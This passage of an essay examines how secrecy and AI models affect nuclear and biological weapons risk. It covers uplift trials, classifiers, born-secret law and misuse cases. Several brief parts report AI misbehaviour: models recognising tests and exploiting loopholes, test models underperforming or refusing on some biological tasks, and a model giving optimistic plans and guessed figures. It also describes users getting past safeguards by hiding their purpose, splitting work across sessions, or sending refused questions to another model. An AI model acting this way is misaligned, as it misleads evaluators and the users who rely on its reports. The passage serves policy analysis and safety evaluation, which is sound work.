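In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, tried something similar alone. To show that governments needed to guard plutonium better, he wrote a paper on how a terrorist group might design a crude plutonium bomb. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised him but gave him no classified information. Lange recalls in *Rally 'Round the Cannon* that Phillips got an A, and that the heavy publicity convinced much of the public that no nuclear secrets were left.

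The paper was much weaker evidence than the Livermore design. Dyson later wrote that the sketch was far too rough for anyone to ask meaningfully whether the bomb would explode. He was frightened by how quickly a twenty-year-old had collected the information. Phillips got some of it by telephoning companies under false pretences rather than from libraries. His work is some evidence of how easy it was to gather information by the mid-1970s, but almost none of whether a student could design a bomb that worked. In 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy asked Phillips for a copy, which suggests that at least one official thought the paper might be useful. Phillips reported the approach to the FBI.

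### Project Bacchus

For the biological test, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Defense Department, secretly built a small production plant in the late 1990s at the Nevada Test Site, where the United States had once tested nuclear weapons. Officials said they wanted to know how hard and expensive such a plant would be to build, and whether anything about it could be detected from outside, according to AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001). The reference page *Nevada Test Site* reports that the team used low-cost commercial equipment and produced a small quantity of a harmless substitute for anthrax.

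*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reported that Pentagon officials thought the project had shown how easily a terrorist group or hostile state could build a plant capable of making pounds of deadly germs. The project also suggested that anyone who could build such a plant could hide it fairly easily. A plutonium programme on the scale Henry described would be much more conspicuous.

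Bacchus is weaker evidence about who could do this, because Livermore had deliberately chosen people without relevant experience, while Miller and colleagues describe the builders of the plant as Pentagon experts. The result shows that the equipment was easy to get, as the cost accounts already suggested, and that skilled people could use it, but not that beginners could. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, warned that projects of this kind encourage "mirror-imaging", the assumption that an enemy would approach a technical problem as the analyst does. Eby and Germain had made a similar point about the physicists who chose the more interesting bomb.

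Outsiders also have little evidence to check. They can read a censored report on the Livermore experiment, but they know about Bacchus mainly from what officials told reporters after its existence became public.

Secrecy about the project also caused diplomatic problems. The Bush administration maintained that Bacchus was defensive and therefore legal under the Biological Weapons Convention, but Tucker points out that the United States had left it and two other secret projects out of its voluntary annual reports to other members. One of those projects, the CIA's copy of part of a Soviet germ bomb, drew stronger legal objections because the treaty bans delivery devices more strictly than it bans organisms. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections to check compliance with the treaty in 2001 in significant part because it wanted to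 keep such work secret.

### The stages nobody tested

Each test covered only part of the way to a weapon:

| Stage | Nth Country Experiment | Phillips | Project Bacchus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Three new physics PhDs, with expert support | One undergraduate | Government experts |
| Design or method | Complete design on paper | Rough sketch | Working process |
| Dangerous material or organism | Assumed to be available | Assumed to be available | Replaced with a harmless one |
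| Making the product | Assumed to be possible | Not attempted | Small quantity |
| Use as a weapon | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |

By the mid-1960s, the three Livermore physicists, all outsiders to weapons work, had apparently worked out a usable bomb design from what the government and others had published. They never had to obtain plutonium, shape it or assemble a bomb without killing themselves. Obtaining the material is probably the hardest part, so their success is less alarming than it sounds. Still, it is evidence that neither state origin nor a small cleared community kept first-generation bomb design out of reach.

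Bacchus did not test whether people could obtain a real pathogen or spread it, the two steps at which Aum Shinrikyo failed. Published tests of DNA providers' screening, which are relevant to obtaining some pathogens, have found that it does not reliably stop the orders it should. There is no comparable test of dispersal by beginners, so the evidence on that step still comes from old military programmes and a few failed attackers.

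The Livermore experiment also had no comparison group. The laboratory could have directly estimated how much delay secrecy could cause by giving the same task to a second team with access to the classified reports and comparing the times. Historians still disagree about the length of that delay. Trials of people using AI models can make this kind of comparison.

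## Tests of AI models: biological results and the missing nuclear ones

To measure uplift, researchers give one group of people access to an AI model and ask a second group to do the same task without it. Biologists have published several studies of this kind, but no comparable result on nuclear weapons design appears to be public.

The cheapest method is to ask a model a set of questions and compare its score with those of human experts. This mainly measures explicit knowledge. Questions about why an experiment failed can also capture some of an expert's judgement, but only the part that someone could put into words. A high score doesn't show that a beginner would know what to ask the model or could carry out its answers.

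In a planning study, people write a plan, usually with a model's help, and specialists grade it. This can show whether people are able to get explicit knowledge from a model and fit it together. Like John Phillips's term paper, the study ends before anyone has to make anything.

Laboratory trials go further by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model and counting how many complete a harmless task at the bench. Success takes tacit skill as well as information, so these trials are the most direct test of whether a model can replace an experienced colleague. They are slow, however, and companies release newer models before the results come out.

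Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that there was little laboratory evidence before their trial. Participants in the public studies of 2023 and 2024 mostly planned in writing or looked things up, and the few hands-on studies were very small or very short. The models used in these early studies are also long out of date.

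### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. Human experts averaged 0.221 out of 1. In September 2026, the American AI company Anthropic reported a score of 0.58 for its model Claude Mythos 5.1. The score appeared in the model's system card, a document that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks.

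That gap is far too large to be measurement error, but small differences between models mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Scores have also levelled off. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of an earlier system card, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.483 and its successor Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574, about the same as the models that followed. Either the models have stopped improving at this kind of virology, or the test can no longer detect their improvement.

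People who use a model may score lower than the model does on its own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on tasks they could do at a computer. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and just over 17 per cent with them, an increase by a factor of about three and a half. The odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them, which is above the experts' average.

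On one test, the models gave novices no advantage. Those with a model scored 0.534 and those without one scored 0.582, which the researchers treat as a tie. Everyone taking that test had received the key scientific paper, and the researchers suspect that this changed the task from finding the right literature to understanding it. If they are right, much of the models' help on other tests was in finding published knowledge, and such help is most useful in a field that publishes nearly everything.

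### The largest laboratory trial

Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks together served as a proxy for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to work out which supplies they needed.

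Of the 153 participants, 76 could use the ordinary internet, including videos. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some biological questions. The main measure of success, registered before the trial, was finishing the three central tasks. Four people with the models and five people without them finished all three.

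| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Finished the cell culture task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Finished the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. By convention, researchers look for a value below 0.05, and only the last row meets that standard. That row leaves out 25 people who quit or missed too many sessions, though almost equal numbers came from each group.

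The trial had only nine successes, too few to detect a moderate effect on its main measure. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled success or cut it by about three quarters. The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis is weaker evidence because they chose it after the trial, but it still makes a tenfold gain very unlikely for these people using these models.

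People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Their group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it finished cell culture about six days sooner. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because everyone who reaches a later step in a task has already passed the earlier ones.

The clearest sign that models helped participants in the trial was in growing cells, which is largely a manual skill. The models were least useful on a task that required them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, where they often gave wrong answers. These results do not fit well with the usual assumption that models supply explicit knowledge and leave tacit skill to the user. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Some of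 the failures therefore came from bad explicit information, which a better model might correct even if users' manual skill did not improve.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos of people working at a lab bench show movements that a written protocol leaves out, so some of what apprentices once learned only by standing beside an expert is now public. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models had helped.

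The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had an equipped laboratory, a stock of supplies and a harmless goal. As in the Livermore experiment and Project Bacchus, nobody had to obtain a dangerous material or use the result as a weapon. The models they used were also more than a year old by December 2026, so the trial cannot show what a newer model would have done.

### Developers' own trials

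Anthropic tests each major model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known kind of weapon. It meets the second if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

The company says it is hard to be sure whether its recent models meet the first threshold, so it protects them as if they do. The laboratory trial does not contradict this, because Hong and colleagues tested older models, and their failure to find a significant difference does not show that there is none.

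In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the second threshold, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than it had been for earlier models. The company thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. Its strongest evidence came from a planning exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, spent 16 hours on a defensive problem in plant disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

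Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists. The specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. With only five or six teams, one unusually good pair can change the result. The exercise can suggest that specialists lose some of their advantage when everyone uses AI, but it cannot measure uplift directly because every team had the model. The 72.5 days is the graders' guess about a hypothetical group.

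Anthropic did run one trial of Mythos 5 with a comparison group, in which seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. It reports that the model gave significant uplift. Ten people is a very small sample, and an earlier trial shows how unstable such results can be. In a virology planning test described in *RSP Evaluations*, people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, and none produced a complete protocol. People using Opus 4.6 made 6.6 errors, while those using Opus 4.5, an older model, made only 5.6. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this task than its predecessor, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

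Anthropic also asks specialists to rate how much a model helps them, from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2, which meant that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge outside their own fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

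The comments are more informative than the ratings. Mythos 5.1's plans were optimistic and understated practical obstacles until someone objected, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it caught these errors, while others carried them forward. Using weapons designers' computer codes likewise required knowing which parts to trust. If models keep this weakness, they will help experienced people most, because beginners will have trouble telling a sound plan from one that only reads well.

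The newest results are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, which reports that graders thought the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and that no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams in June worked on different problems, so the fall from 72.5 days to 15 does not mean that the models got worse. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agrees that the model falls short of the second threshold. He complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have crossed it, and doubts that this method will give advance warning of a model that does.

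An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, raises some of the same concerns, though it also accepts the company's conclusion about the second threshold. Its main criticism is that the conclusion rests on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders access for other kinds of risk. Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and sells the model, but it did publish the details, which allowed others to find these faults.

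Most of these figures describe what a model can do with its protections removed. Fable, the public version of Anthropic's newest model, is the same model as Mythos but with stronger biology and cybersecurity protections, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An ordinary user should therefore get less help with dangerous biology than the testers did.

### What remains uncertain

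More than 100 experts helped to produce the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out in February 2026, the same month as the laboratory trial. In it, Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

Refusals would lower a model's scores on biological tests, so testers usually work with a version that developers have trained to answer everything. Anthropic noticed that even these versions of Mythos 5 and 5.1 refused or did worse than they could on a small fraction of the biological tasks. The company does not think this affected its conclusions, but if it is wrong, the published scores are too low.

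Bengio and colleagues also describe AI abilities as "jagged", because a system can solve very hard problems and fail at some that look easier, so a benchmark score is a poor guide to performance on similar tasks. Hong and colleagues, citing the same report, observe that researchers have rarely studied whether good scores lead to better laboratory work. Their own trial found a much smaller effect than the computer-based study of novices did, but the two studies used different people and tasks, so the difference alone does not show how much ability is lost in moving from computer-based tasks to laboratory work.

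Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The laboratory trial illustrates the problem, because its models were already half a year old when the results appeared.

### Nuclear tests behind closed doors

In April 2024, specialists from the NNSA, the agency that runs American warhead production, began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency's staff spent a year trying to misuse Claude models before the two organisations began to develop protections,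 including a filter for nuclear conversations. Neither account reports any findings about what the models could do. The decision to build a filter suggests that the testers saw something worth filtering, but caution alone would also explain it.

The testing is now an official programme. The Department of Energy's *AI* states that the department, through the NNSA, leads the US government's evaluation of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk, but again gives no results. The testing also depends on a company's relations with a single government. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported in March that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. No private group could replace the NNSA, whereas a company that loses a biological testing partner can look for another at a university or a non-profit.

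System cards add very little about nuclear testing. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 lists conclusions on "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" risks. By June, the company's weapons thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had adopted a newer version of its safety policy by then, so the change may reflect how it defines its thresholds and does not show that nuclear testing stopped.

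*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) has a chapter whose heading covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none of the multiple-choice questions Amazon used to measure hazardous knowledge were about nuclear weapons. There were 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry.

Researchers can publish nuclear tests of AI models when the subject is policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and asked models what they would advise. The answers varied by model, and how often a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons depended partly on the country it was advising. These results matter for governments that consult AI, but they don't show whether a model could help someone design a bomb.

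### How classification limits the tests

A test of nuclear weapons knowledge needs an answer key. Under the born-secret doctrine, a correct and detailed key would be Restricted Data, even if its author had used only public sources. An AI company's staff could not lawfully read it without clearances, and it could not circulate among universities as the virology test does. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, a private company cannot easily assess these risks alone because nuclear information is sensitive.

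Publishing a model's score on a detailed question could also confirm that its answer was accurate. Officials were reluctant to censor outsiders' articles because doing so carried the same risk.

A modern Nth Country Experiment could compare two teams of young physicists, one with an AI model and one without. This would provide the missing nuclear result, but it would also produce two bomb designs that had to be kept secret. Biologists avoid this problem by using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Nuclear weapons design has no obvious harmless substitute, because even a design on paper is secret.

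According to *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, AI companies have trouble designing good tests or deciding which results should worry them without realistic information about threats and weaknesses. The Forum wants shared tests that need no classified information, and it suggests concentrating on the security of nuclear sites and materials. Such tests would be useful, but they would not show whether models can help with weapons design.

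Secrecy is probably only part of the reason that nuclear results are missing. The Forum's experts regard access to nuclear material as the main obstacle for an attacker, so companies have less reason to build knowledge tests for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. The government could also keep the details of a test secret but leave the verdict unclassified, as it did with the Nth Country Experiment. Officials may prefer to say nothing, since a foreign weapons programme would learn from a public verdict which models were worth using.

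### How much the silence is worth

The lack of published nuclear uplift would be reassuring if researchers who found such uplift would normally publish it. As an invented example, suppose someone believes there is a 20 per cent chance that current models give real help with nuclear weapons design, and that if they do, there is only a 5 per cent chance of a public test showing it. The absence of such a test should then lower that person's estimate to about 19 per cent. If the chance of publication were 60 per cent, as it might be in an open field, the estimate should fall to about 9 per cent.

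Officials would probably say just as little about nuclear tests if every model had failed, so their silence is not a sign of danger either. Biology has most of the alarming results partly because researchers there are free to look for them. There are good reasons to expect AI to matter less for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, above all the scarcity of fissile material. These reasons come from the history and cost of weapons programmes, and public tests of AI models have so far neither confirmed nor weakened them.

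## AI models in use: filters, classification law and government access

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it had built with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's laboratories. After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let the company see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

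Because the NNSA could not share its secrets to check the classifier and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, Anthropic used the NNSA's example prompts to generate artificial ones. It generated more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. NNSA staff checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined it. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

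This avoided part of the problem that keeps nuclear tests of AI unpublished. The NNSA only had to identify the worrying questions, which reveals much less than the correct answers would. But even a list of questions reveals something, so officials may have left out the most sensitive subjects, and the classifier could be weakest on those.

### How often a flag would be right

The published figures also imply that about 220 of the 300 test prompts were worrying and only about 80 were harmless. The classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly, and the other 3.8 per cent were all worrying prompts that it missed. Since it missed 5.2 per cent of the worrying prompts, these must have made up about 73 per cent of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent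 confidence level.

Real users are a very different mix, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose that a million conversations touch on nuclear subjects and that ten of them are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. Both numbers are invented. At the tested detection rate, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the attempts, but the value of a flag would depend almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

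| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.6% | 36,000 | 0.03% |

To show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, Anthropic would need to test about 300,000 harmless prompts without a single error.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real conversations, where it raised false alarms by flagging people who were discussing nuclear news from the Middle East. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. If such a step cleared 99 per cent of false alarms and kept 95 per cent of real attempts (again invented figures), the 1,000 false alarms in the table would fall to ten, and nine real attempts would still be flagged.

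The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This was a fairer test than the artificial prompts, but the testers wrote deliberately alarming requests, and a real weapon-maker would probably try to sound innocent. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rates from real use.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* highlighted that the classifier missed 5.2 per cent of harmful conversations. If each harmful request independently had that chance of slipping through, someone who made 20 would have a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one past the classifier, but would almost certainly trigger at least one flag. The classifier is therefore likely to be better at identifying persistent users than at keeping all harmful information from them.

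### Whether there is anything to filter

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the classifier "security theater". According to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

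Anthropic replies that government specialists are checking for exactly this. In Briefly's digest of the same WIRED article, Marina Favaro, who oversees the company's national security policy, says the NNSA tested models to find out whether they "could create or exacerbate nuclear risks" and has continued to test later ones. The company also argues that someone needs to monitor models as they become more capable.

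Khlaaf's premise is weaker than it looks. The three physicists in the Livermore experiment also lacked nuclear secrets but made considerable progress with public sources, and a capable model might do the same. Her argument is stronger for advanced weapons, because much of the important information about them is still secret.

A filter can still be worth having against an unlikely danger if it rarely inconveniences honest users. But it could also confirm sensitive information, as officials once feared that censoring an article would. A patient user could get hints from seeing which technical answers the filter blocked and which it allowed. A filter that only alerted the company would reveal less.

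### Could a model be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that an AI model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb could already be Restricted Data under American law, even if the model assembled them entirely from public texts. The born-secret doctrine makes no exception for information that a machine produced. The government could subpoena the developer, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone “about to” break the law.

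They extend the argument to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If users can retrieve nuclear information from the weights, all or the relevant part of them might be secret from the moment training put the information there. A company could then discover that its uncleared staff had created something they were not entitled to possess. No one knows how to separate the nuclear part of a model's weights cleanly from the rest, so in practice the classification might have to cover the whole model. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret.

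The law's intent requirement is a serious obstacle. AI companies clearly do not intend to injure the United States, so a case against them would depend on whether they had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson note that the judge in the *Progressive* case seemed to assume this requirement was met once he had found the article potentially harmful. They add that AI companies have publicly warned about the risk. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to models that posed real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

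A general warning about future models differs from a belief about a particular piece of information. Treating the two as the same would also punish companies for being frank, since a developer that tested its models and published its worries would create evidence against itself, while a careless competitor would not. The argument better supports a court order to delay a release than a criminal conviction, which would require proof of the developer's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt.

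Zhang and Henderson also see "a high chance" of liability when a model combines public sources. The case law does not support that much confidence, because the *Progressive* case never settled whether the First Amendment allows the government to suppress a combination of public facts. A court would also have to decide whether a model's answer is anyone's speech and, if so, whose.

An Energy Department rule requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to personally approve the classification of privately generated information. They could not do this for millions of chatbot answers, but a single decision about a model's weights before release would be much more manageable.

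The federal law might also prevent individual states from regulating nuclear information in AI models. Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set clear thresholds and a procedure that smaller developers can use, since informal conversations with officials work only for a few large companies. But they doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest governments might do better to intervene at later stages, which for nuclear weapons would mainly mean guarding and inspecting fissile material.

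### Biological filters

Biology has no legal category like Restricted Data, and no single agency can tell an AI company which conversations are dangerous. Official lists of pathogens and experiments exist, but they govern possession and funding. Each company therefore decides for itself what to block.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of hazards, modelled partly on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and partly on biosafety levels for laboratories. Standards officials, the nuclear laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would all help to write it within six months. The number of bodies involved suggests that the expertise is widely scattered. The schedule looks optimistic, since American officials have long argued over how to define dangerous biological research.

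Anthropic designed its biological classifier mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company has placed tighter limits on recent models, especially Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of worrying biological research using its models.

In the first case, the classifier blocked work on a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Its operator had arranged for another company's model to answer questions that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

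In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifier kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company estimates that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system, which took about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

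The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the researchers met little resistance. Anthropic says this was intentional, because these substances do not spread between people and the same research can lead to painkillers. It concludes that a classifier cannot reliably judge a scientist's intent and that the safest way to offer advanced biological help is to verify who users are and where they work.

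Such a programme would resemble the registration of laboratories that handle listed pathogens. It would admit experienced scientists at recognised institutions, so it would do more to stop novices than a state programme or a trusted insider, such as the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. Its administrators would have to decide who is trustworthy, as nuclear officials always have, rather than what information is dangerous, which biologists have never agreed on.

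Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the countries, the institutions and some of the organisms, so outsiders cannot check its judgements. The company also sells the kind of restricted access it recommends, though it did publish cases where its own protections failed.

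### Weapons developers among the users

The same report describes six cases involving conventional weapons, a type of abuse that Anthropic called new, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. One Russian group worked on a swarm of attack drones. A user in China built software for choosing which air defences to jam or suppress, and later changed its default scenario to targets in Taiwan.

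The group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It ran several copies of the model at once: one wrote code, another did research and a third checked the first one's work. Anthropic's protections blocked many requests, but others got through, partly because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed.

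The security specialist Bruce Schneier expects more such cases. In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, Schneier (2026) writes that AI systems "democratize expertise and capability", which he says is usually a good thing. The Yemeni case supports him on software. But according to Anthropic, the developers in these cases already had the hardware and some experience with it. The models replaced scarce programmers, but the developers still had to get the rocket to work when fired.

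Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a similar limit in tests where models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a brightly coloured parked car on 80 per cent of its flights but almost never hit a camouflaged one. Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain important constraints for now.

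None of the report's seven categories of misuse is nuclear, so the report isn't evidence that nobody has tried to get nuclear help from Claude. It does suggest what such help might look like. A nuclear programme also needs ordinary engineering software and purchasing, and one of the Russian users had Claude find intermediaries who could supply European goods despite export controls. Each of those requests looked like routine business, and a classifier trained on indicators of nuclear weapons work could easily miss similar requests from a nuclear programme.

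### What changes with open weights

A company can filter conversations and ban users only when its model runs on computers it controls. Once it releases the weights, users can run the model themselves, remove its refusals and train it on more data, and nobody can recall the copies. Some of the developers in Anthropic's cases had prepared for losing access. The Yemeni group had a simulation toolkit that worked offline, and the user in China who wrote the jamming software ran a separate model on an internal network.

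The remaining protection depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In the drone tests, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 hit the parked car on 15 per cent of flights, compared with 80 per cent for Opus 5. Across all nine levels of difficulty, Kimi K3's hit rate was 1.6 per cent and Opus 5's was 20 per cent. The gap was smaller in some intelligence tasks. When models had to work out where someone lived from a week of posts, Kimi K3's typical error was 26 kilometres and the best Claude model's was 20. These tests did not measure nuclear or biological ability, so they show only that the gap varies greatly with the task.

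Open weights weaken nuclear and biological filters in the same way. Most people with an unfiltered model still could not build a nuclear weapon because they would lack fissile material, but a would-be biological attacker would face fewer physical obstacles. The Atomic Energy Act might allow the American government to stop an American company from releasing weights that contained Restricted Data. There is no comparable law for biology, and there is no practical way in either field to stop a developer in China from releasing weights.

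### Models inside government

The nuclear agencies are using AI as well as guarding against it. Axios reports that Anthropic and the NNSA had been working on ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments. Khlaaf's point about training data would no longer apply to a model that staff had given classified documents to read. Officials would have to guard that copy of the model, and any records of its conversations, as carefully as the documents.

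AI also threatens nuclear secrecy more directly, because a model that is good at hacking could help someone steal a design rather than reconstruct it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that an Anthropic model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours" during government testing. The Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that he attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. Warner was speaking of classified systems in general, not nuclear ones, but if he was right, secrets that clearances and guards have protected for decades may now depend on how quickly officials can fix their software.

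The government has begun to control access to the most capable models. In June, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary security checks for up to a month before release. Ten days later, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company complied by switching both models off for everyone until July. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the result is licensing in practice, under a framework the administration has not published.

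### The cryptography dispute

In late 2026 AI companies came to hold dangerous knowledge that no government had produced. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Encryption protects banking, messages and much else by relying on very hard mathematical problems. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

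*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration also asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not tell whether all of them had agreed. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all agreed.

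The same people say that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, a right to see important findings first, and limits on what customers can do with the models. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results. The proposals resemble the born-secret system, but Reuters could not determine whether they would be binding or who would enforce them.

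As with nuclear weapons, only a small number of people have access to these findings. State origin cannot explain why the findings have stayed secret so far, since private companies made them, and nor can reliance on a scarce material like uranium. Only a few companies have models this capable, and they have strong reasons to cooperate with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said officials were right to decide "who sees what when". Computing power is also a partial chokepoint, because according to VandeHei the companies believe they could plausibly break encryption if they devoted enough computing power to it.

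Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right and a Chinese company is working on the same problem, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead. In their own statement, the companies endorse the argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

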